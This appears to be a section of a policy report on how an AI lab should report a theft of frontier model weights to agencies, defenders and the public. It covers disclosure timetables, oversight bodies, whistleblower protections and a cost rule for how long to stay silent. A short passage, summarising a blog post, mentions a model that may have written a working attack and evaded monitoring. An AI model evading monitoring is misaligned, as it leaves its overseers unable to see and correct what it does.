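An intruder may enter a lab through a flaw in a common remote-access product that the manufacturer doesn't know about. An agency that uses the same flaw to spy abroad, as the NSA used the one behind EternalBlue, would rather the manufacturer didn't fix it. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, a board of government agencies decides whether to tell a manufacturer about such a flaw, and the NSA runs the board's secretariat. A lab that found the flaw in its own logs can avoid this problem by telling the manufacturer and the government at the same time. The lab should be wary if it is asked not to tell the manufacturer and is given no reason and no end date.

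The agency may also be in conflict with the lab. Anthropic had two serious disputes with the US government in 2026, neither about a theft.

The first dispute began because Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In August a district judge found that the government had penalised Anthropic mainly for criticising it (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different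 law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

The second dispute is closer to a report of stolen weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had earlier declined to pause the release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Two weeks later, the government relaxed the order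 for a list of approved partners.

A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that if a claimed weakness can lead to a shutdown, a theft the lab reports could too. CIRCIA will stop regulators from using a report to punish the victim, but a Pentagon official who cites the theft when deciding what to buy could argue that purchasing decisions aren't regulation. CISA's role is also mixed, since it has been helping to build the classified system for deciding which models deserve government scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*.

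The fear may be exaggerated. Anthropic promptly told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses its models found later in the year, so the disputes hadn't ended its cooperation. But a lab has less reason to report a theft, which makes it look careless, than a discovery, which makes it look capable. The safest arrangement would be for a small team at the receiving agency to handle theft reports. The team would have no part in buying or licensing models, and would need the lab's consent to name it to anyone involved in those decisions.

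### EPIC v. NSA

In February 2010, newspapers reported that Google had contacted the NSA after the Aurora attack. The same day, the privacy group EPIC asked the agency for records of its dealings with Google, including any agreement to work together and any messages about Gmail's encryption. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records, an answer lawyers call a Glomar response.

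In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NSA. A 1959 law says that no other law requires the agency to reveal its activities, and the court held that any contact with a private company counts as an activity. EPIC argued that an unsolicited message from Google would reveal only what Google had done, but the court thought it irrelevant who had started the conversation. The NSA didn't have to search for the records or show that releasing them would do any particular harm, and a former NSA director's public remarks about working with companies like Google made no difference.

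The court also had a practical concern that companies might hesitate to call the NSA if anyone could find out that they had. That is probably true, and a hacked lab would benefit from the secrecy. But if a lab warned the NSA of a theft and the agency did nothing, the same rule would hide the failure. The ruling binds only people asking the NSA, so the lab could at least announce that it had reported the theft and when.

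### People the channel doesn't reach

CISA's chemical security files included the names of employees and visitors it had checked for links to terrorism. It had never collected their addresses, so after the break-in it had to ask the companies to tell them, which the companies were free to refuse. CISA notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Foreigners at risk from a stolen model are even harder to reach. While the Commerce Department's June order was fully in force, Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to let British officials try Mythos and see what a thief could do with it. Britain would probably hear of a theft from the NSA anyway, but a hospital in Kenya or Brazil has no such partner. When the lab first calls the agency, it should ask which governments the agency will tell and by when. The lab can then warn the other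 governments itself, using only what it found in its own logs.

### Who can look inside

The public can't inspect these channels, so someone with access has to. Possible reviewers differ mainly in what they can see and whom they can tell.

| Check | What the reviewers see | Whom they can tell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The agency's files, including secret ones | Congress, and usually the public | Slow, and sees little of the lab |
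| Closed briefing to Congress | What the agency presents | Colleagues with access | Members can't warn the public |
| Independent review board | What companies and agencies agree to provide | The public | An administration can dissolve it |
| Publication after a fixed time | A short account of the case | Everyone | Officials may keep postponing it |
| Whistleblower | Whatever he or she happens to know | Government bodies | May lose his or her job |
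| Embedded assessor | What the lab opens to outsiders | The public, after redactions | May never hear of the theft |

Inspectors general have the best record of checking these channels. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had issued warnings late. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA's automatic exchange of technical clues about attacks had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 105 in 2024, when a single company supplied 89% of the clues in its public collection. The inspectors asked 135 participants for their views and got ten replies. But the report covered 2023 and 2024 and came out in September 2025, far too late to help with any one lab's warning. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

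**Congress** could be told of a theft sooner. Federal agencies already have to notify it within seven days of concluding that they have suffered a major incident. Lawmakers could extend the rule to make any agency told of a theft of frontier weights brief the leaders of the intelligence committees privately by the same deadline. But a member who dislikes what he hears can do little about it. After being briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president by hand that he couldn't consult his staff or lawyers about it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter.

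The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, showed what an independent board can do when it reported in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. Because a presidential order had created the board, ending its work did not require a vote in Congress. Congress could create a new board by law and give it the power to demand documents, which the old one lacked.

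Publication after a fixed time would expose cases that the other reviewers missed. After a year, say, the agency would publish the date of the lab's report and how the agency responded, unless an official gave the inspector general a written reason to wait another six months. Congress would have to explicitly override the 1959 law for this rule to apply to the NSA.

### Could an insider report a hidden theft?

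All of those checks start from a report. If the lab tells nobody, the only people who can reveal the theft are those inside.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI labs unevenly. Any employee who reports a violation of the law is protected from retaliation, but hiding a theft that has hurt nobody may not be a violation. Employees who work on critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. This covers an engineer who fears that the thief will use the model to make a biological weapon, but not one who fears that human hackers will use it against hospitals. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight.

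An employee could still report a misleading claim about security, because a large developer may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, failing to report a covered theft would break federal law, and California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who told the government. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that neither contractors nor outside evaluators are protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors and protect reports of security lapses that could allow a theft, even if none had happened.

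Outside evaluators matter more now because some of them work inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described a similar scheme with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

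METR's staff could therefore probably publish the fact that Anthropic had hidden a theft. It is less certain that OpenAI's assessors could do the same, because security may fall outside their scope and the company could call the theft confidential. Assessors at either company could report the theft to the FBI. Federal trade-secret law protects anyone who tells an official about a secret in confidence, solely to report a suspected crime, and stealing weights is a crime. The law doesn't stop a lab from ending an assessor's access afterwards, so contracts should state that assessors may report a theft to named agencies without asking the lab.

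An assessor would first have to find out about the hack. One working at OpenAI in April 2023 might have heard about the hacked forum at the company-wide meeting, but a lab that meant to hide a theft would tell fewer people. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine information security and return after serious incidents. They describe four levels of assurance and judge that the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

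### The risk of adding readers

Every additional reviewer could leak the report or have it stolen, and fear of that can lead contributors to stop sharing. The Record reported that the number of clues shared through CISA's exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

As an invented example, suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking a report. With ten readers, the chance of a leak is

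1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

and with 20 it is 9.5%. Suppose also that the agency mishandles one report in five, and that the ten extra readers would catch half of those failures. They then prevent a failure in 10% of cases and cause a leak in another 4.6%, so they are worth having unless a leak does more than about twice the harm of a mishandled report.

A leak could easily do serious harm while the intruder is still in the lab's network, because the lab might lose its next model. Once the intruder is out, a leak would usually matter much less. Reviewers also need fewer details than the people hunting the intruder. For example, an inspector general checking whether CISA acted on a report can start with the date the report arrived and the date somebody replied.

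## A worked timetable for one theft

Suppose a privately held American lab has trained, but not released, a model that can find unknown flaws in common hospital and office software within a day. One Tuesday evening, an engineer notices that a storage machine sent a terabyte of data out of the network over the past week, which is the size of the model's weights. The transfer ended four days ago, so it's too late to stop it by cutting the connection. The programs on the storage machine resemble those of a hacking group that works for a foreign government, so the lab suspects a state. On Tuesday afternoon, somebody also logged in as a colleague who was on a plane, so the lab has to assume that the intruder is still inside.

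The lab has prepared a little. Its chief executive decides whom to tell and what to tell them. If nobody can reach her, the security chief decides. Both have met a local FBI agent and have his number.

### From the first hour to the first year

In the table, "required" marks reports the lab must make under the rules in force in early December 2026, and "choice" marks anything it could legally skip.

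| When | What the lab knows | Who hears what | What the lab holds back | What ends the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A full copy has left, and the intruder may still be inside | Chief executive, security chief, lead lawyer and FBI agent: all of it, by phone (choice) | The news, from other staff | Each person hears on getting a job to do |
| Day 1 | Three footholds, and tools like a state group's | FBI and CISA: a one-page notice (choice). Board: the theft, and the date when silence lapses (choice) | The theft, from everyone else outside | The intruder's expulsion, or day 21 |
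| Day 3 | Five footholds, and which products the model can break | Software makers: the flaws, as routine reports (choice). Other labs: the intruder's servers, with a date before which they shouldn't block them (choice) | The theft, from software makers, and what the thief took, from other labs | The public announcement |
| Day 7 | Eight footholds, and no sign of a second theft | European AI Office: a first report, due by day 5 (required). Hospitals, banks and utilities: precautions, through their sector centres (choice). Allied governments: the theft, through US agencies (choice) | The theft and the lab's name, from the sectors | The public announcement |
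| Day 30 | The intruder has been out since day 14, but the thief almost certainly has another copy | The public: the theft, the dates and the model's abilities in outline (choice). AI Office: an update, due by day 33 (required) | The suspected state, unpatched flaws, and how the lab recognises the intruder | A government accusation, patches, and new defences |
| Day 90 | How the intruder got in | AI Office: the final report (required). FBI and CISA: the full report (choice). Other labs and suppliers: the mistake that let the thief in (choice) | Classified evidence about the thief | Declassification, or a source that no longer needs protecting |
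| One year | Whether any attacks have shown signs of the model | The public: what the lab repaired, and how fast it and the agencies acted (choice) | Details of defences still in use | Replacement of those defences |

On day 1 the chief executive writes down that the lab will stay silent to protect the search for the intruder's footholds, and that the silence will end when the intruder is expelled or on day 21, whichever comes first. The lab expels the intruder on day 14. The FBI then asks in writing for silence until day 30, because police in a friendly country plan to seize a server that the intruder used. The chief executive agrees because the request is tied to a specific operation and has an end date.

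The public statement will not satisfy everybody. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment and others called for more transparency after OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The lab can expect a similar response, so its statement should give the dates it called the FBI and CISA.

### How little of the timetable is compulsory

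The lab owes the European reports because it signed the EU's code of practice. It would be risky for its lawyers to object that it never released the model in Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for labs that have to comply with the code, quotes European Commission guidance under which a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, long before release.

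The lab would have more duties if CISA's pending rule were in force, if its shares were publicly traded, or if a patient had died in an attack that used the model, but none of those added duties would include warning a hospital.

In June, Anthropic proposed requiring labs to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that would lead them to reasonably believe it had happened. The report would go to a government agency, which would share it with other agencies and the national laboratories. In the invented case, that deadline falls a day after the expulsion, so a report made then would be too late for the FBI to help with it. A legal deadline that long is useful mainly for making a lab report a theft it would otherwise keep quiet about.

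### A rule for deciding when to stop waiting

The lab can work out how long to stay silent by comparing two daily amounts. It should keep quiet while

expected daily gain from silence > expected daily harm to people not warned

Say that full containment, meaning that the lab closes every foothold and investigators find the servers the thief used, is worth 100 units. The units could be millions of dollars or anything else, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same ones. At the start the chance of full containment is 10%. Each quiet day of searching adds 5 percentage points, so silence gains

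0.05 × 100 = 5 units a day

Meanwhile the thief may be attacking people who don't know they should protect themselves. Only the damage that a warning would prevent counts, because the rest happens either way. If a warning would prevent 2 units of damage a day, the lab should wait.

By day 14 the intruder is out and the chance of containment has reached 80%. The police think seizing the server on day 29 would add 15 points to that chance, but only if the thief hasn't read about the theft first. Spread over the 15 days of waiting, that is a gain of 1 point, or 1 unit, a day, while each day of waiting allows 2 units of preventable harm, so the warning is due on day 15. If the lab told nobody until day 30, it would gain 15 more units but allow 30 units of preventable harm.

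If the harm were 6 units a day, it would exceed the gain from the start. The lab should warn people immediately, even though the intruder would still be inside and the warning would make the search worse.

### Why defenders hear before the public

Those figures are for a single announcement that everybody hears, including the thief. The lab can do better by splitting it into private and public warnings. Suppose private warnings to software makers and sector centres prevent three-quarters of the harm, and the risk of a leak reduces the gain from silence by a fifth. In the first two weeks, the private warnings then prevent 1.5 units of harm a day and reduce the gain from silence by 1 unit. They are worth sending straight away, and they wait until days 3 and 7 only because somebody has to test the products and write the precautions.

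After that, a public announcement would prevent only the remaining quarter of the harm, so it can wait longer.

| Period | Daily gain from keeping the public waiting | Harm an announcement would prevent, if total harm is 2 | The same, if total harm is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Days 15 to 29 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| From day 30 | About 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the total harm is 2 units, the public learns of the theft on day 30, as in the timetable. If it is 6 units, the public learns on day 15, and the police can't surprise the thieves. In both cases, a lab that refused to split the warning would face a worse choice.

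The split also shows how the lab should respond if the police ask for more time. On day 29, they might say that the seizure needs another 30 days. The seizure is still worth 12 units (15, less the fifth lost to possible leaks), but over 30 days that is 0.4 units a day, which is less than the 0.5 units of harm a day. The lab should therefore refuse, however long it has already waited.

In practice, all these numbers are guesses, and the lab has a reason to overestimate the benefit of silence. The worst exaggerations are easy to catch, because silence can't add 5 percentage points a day for more than 20 days without the probability passing 100%. The harm also changes over time, since a thief may need days to get the model running and will use it better after a month of practice, so the lab should recalculate at least weekly.

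The rule leaves out the public's interest in knowing how well labs guard their models, which can't be measured as daily harm. Under the rule, if a theft endangered nobody, any small gain from silence would justify staying silent for years. The chief executive therefore needs an expiry date for the silence as well as a calculation.

### Three variants of the theft

| When | Research secrets but no weights | A criminal who threatens to publish the weights | First news from classified intelligence |
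|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Same calls | Same calls, and the lab asks the criminal for a sample | The FBI tells the cleared security chief that a theft probably happened |
| Day 1 | Notice to FBI and CISA | Software makers and sector centres get their warnings | The lab starts searching six months of traffic, without telling staff why |
| Day 3 | Other labs get the intruder's servers, and engineers check for sabotage | The public hears before the criminal's deadline | The search finds nothing, and software makers get flaws as routine reports |
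| Day 7 | The AI Office has probably had its report | The AI Office has had its report, and defenders get an update | CISA sends precautions to the sectors, with no mention of a theft |
| Day 30 | The public hears that a thief took research, but not which | The public hears whether copies are circulating | The FBI's request lapses unless it renews it with reasons |
| Day 90 | Other labs learn how the thief got in | Other labs learn how the thief got in | An inspector general checks whether the secrecy is still needed |
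| One year | A public account of the repairs | A public account of the repairs and any known attacks | A public account, if the source is safe or the lab has found its own evidence |

Theft of **research secrets** is harder to detect. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, points out that a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code. Those lines could leave in an ordinary email or somebody's memory, without the terabyte of outgoing traffic that would show up in a log. The lab may therefore never know whether any secrets were taken, and it should state this in its notices.

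Hospitals have nothing to protect themselves against in this variant, so the sector warnings are unnecessary. Thiergart adds that stolen secrets also give a rival better information for sabotaging the company, so the engineers who run the lab's training need to hear by day 3 and check their code and data for tampering. The public statement should leave out which method the thief took, since naming it would show other rivals where to look. But if the secret is dangerous by itself, such as a way of breaking widely used encryption, the people who depend on that encryption need a warning about as urgently as they would for stolen weights.

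**A criminal who makes threats** already knows that the lab knows. Silence may still help the police, but it no longer keeps the intruder unaware, so most of its value has gone. The possible harm is also much larger. Say that preventable harm is 2 units a day while one gang has the model and 20 if anyone can download it, and that there is a 30% chance the gang publishes. The expected harm from then on is

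0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 units a day

which is more than silence was worth even at its best. Paying wouldn't change this much, since the gang could keep a copy.

The gang may be bluffing, though, and a public statement would confirm to buyers that the weights are real. So the lab should ask for a sample of the weights, which it can compare with its own file in minutes. While it waits, it should warn defenders, because the advice about login pages will be useful to some hospitals even if the sample is fake. If the sample is genuine, the lab should announce the theft before the deadline.

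**A theft known only from intelligence** fits the decision rule worst. Suppose the lab's weak search leaves a 74% chance that the warning was right, as in the earlier example. The expected harm of staying silent is then 0.74 × 2, or about 1.5 units a day. If the agency values its source at 3 units a day, the rule favors silence, and may keep favoring it for years because a good source can stay useful that long. Disclosure then has to come through the 30-day request and the inspector general.

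In the meantime, the lab can act as long as its actions don't point to the source. It can search six months of traffic, which hides the week that matters, and report flaws to manufacturers, which labs do anyway. If the search finds the copy, the lab has its own evidence and can return to the main timetable at hour 1. The lab may be unable to pass the classified warning to the European AI Office, so its lawyers should ask the FBI that week what the lab may tell Brussels. The intelligence-sharing that Mitch and colleagues propose should include rules for this situation.

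### How published plans and exercises compare

Labs publish little about what they would do hour by hour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes two internal plans, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents. Staff would assess an incident's severity, investigate it, and decide whether any law requires a report or other outreach is advisable. OpenAI promises to report "within the required deadlines", but gives no timetable of its own. For the invented theft, a company that did only what the law required would tell only the European AI Office, by day 5.

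Generic plans cover the first hour better than the following month. *AI Model Theft*, a template playbook, has staff report a confirmed theft of weights to the technology chief, the security chief and the lawyers. Nexus SecOps' *SC-112* is a ready-made exercise in which a senior engineer steals a $45 million model. It takes three to four hours and six to eight players from security, data science, legal and personnel. The main damage in the scenario is to the company's competitive advantage, so players could do well without considering harm to others, such as hospitals.

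The closest thing to the timetable is *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a blog post that its author offers as an early proposal for criticism. It concerns a model that may have written a working attack and evaded monitoring, rather than a theft. The lab spends the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. By hour 24 an independent evaluator is checking the lab's account, by hour 48 officials are deciding whom to warn, and by hour 72 the public is being told something.

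Two of those steps would need changing for a theft. The author wants the lab to pause access to the model where possible, which could alert an intruder who is still using it. The author also has the public told by day 3 because users will notice restrictions and start guessing, but nobody outside the lab would notice that a file had been copied. The outside check is worth adopting, and in the invented case a security firm could confirm by day 3 that the whole file was taken, so that agencies don't depend on the lab's word. The author also recommends keeping a written record of who made each decision, when and why, and using a pre-arranged technical channel with a foreign government before accusing anyone in public.

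Governments have held exercises too. In June 2024, CISA ran one on an AI security incident with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. CISA did not disclose what the incident was, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), so outsiders can't tell whether it involved stolen weights.

More is public about three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival model appeared that had similar abilities, few safeguards and weights anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. A gang that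 published stolen weights would put a government in nearly the same position.

The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, which supports telling hospitals before the public. They also spent time arguing about whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. These are impressions from a simulation, and nobody measured whether the warnings would have stopped an attack. But the lack of a definition is easy to fix. A lab and the FBI could agree now that, for example, a terabyte of unexplained traffic from a machine that holds weights requires a phone call within the hour.

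### Signs of a bad decision

Several things would suggest that a lab was handling a theft badly, and an employee, board member or inspector could spot most of them without knowing any technical details:

- Nobody can name the person who decides. The security team then waits for the lawyers, the lawyers wait for the chief executive, and the lab stays silent without anyone having chosen silence.
- The silence has no expiry date, or each time the date arrives somebody produces a new reason. The reason given on day 40 should be one that the lab could have written down on day 1, or one that rests on something it has learned since.
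- The lab denies the theft in public. A spokesperson who never discusses security incidents can decline to comment without giving anything away, but a false denial makes every later statement harder to believe, including the warnings. It may also be illegal in California if it misrepresents how the lab manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic's proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required disclosures.
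- Defenders learn of the danger from the press. A hospital that reads about the stolen model in a newspaper is starting its precautions on the same morning as every criminal who reads the same article.
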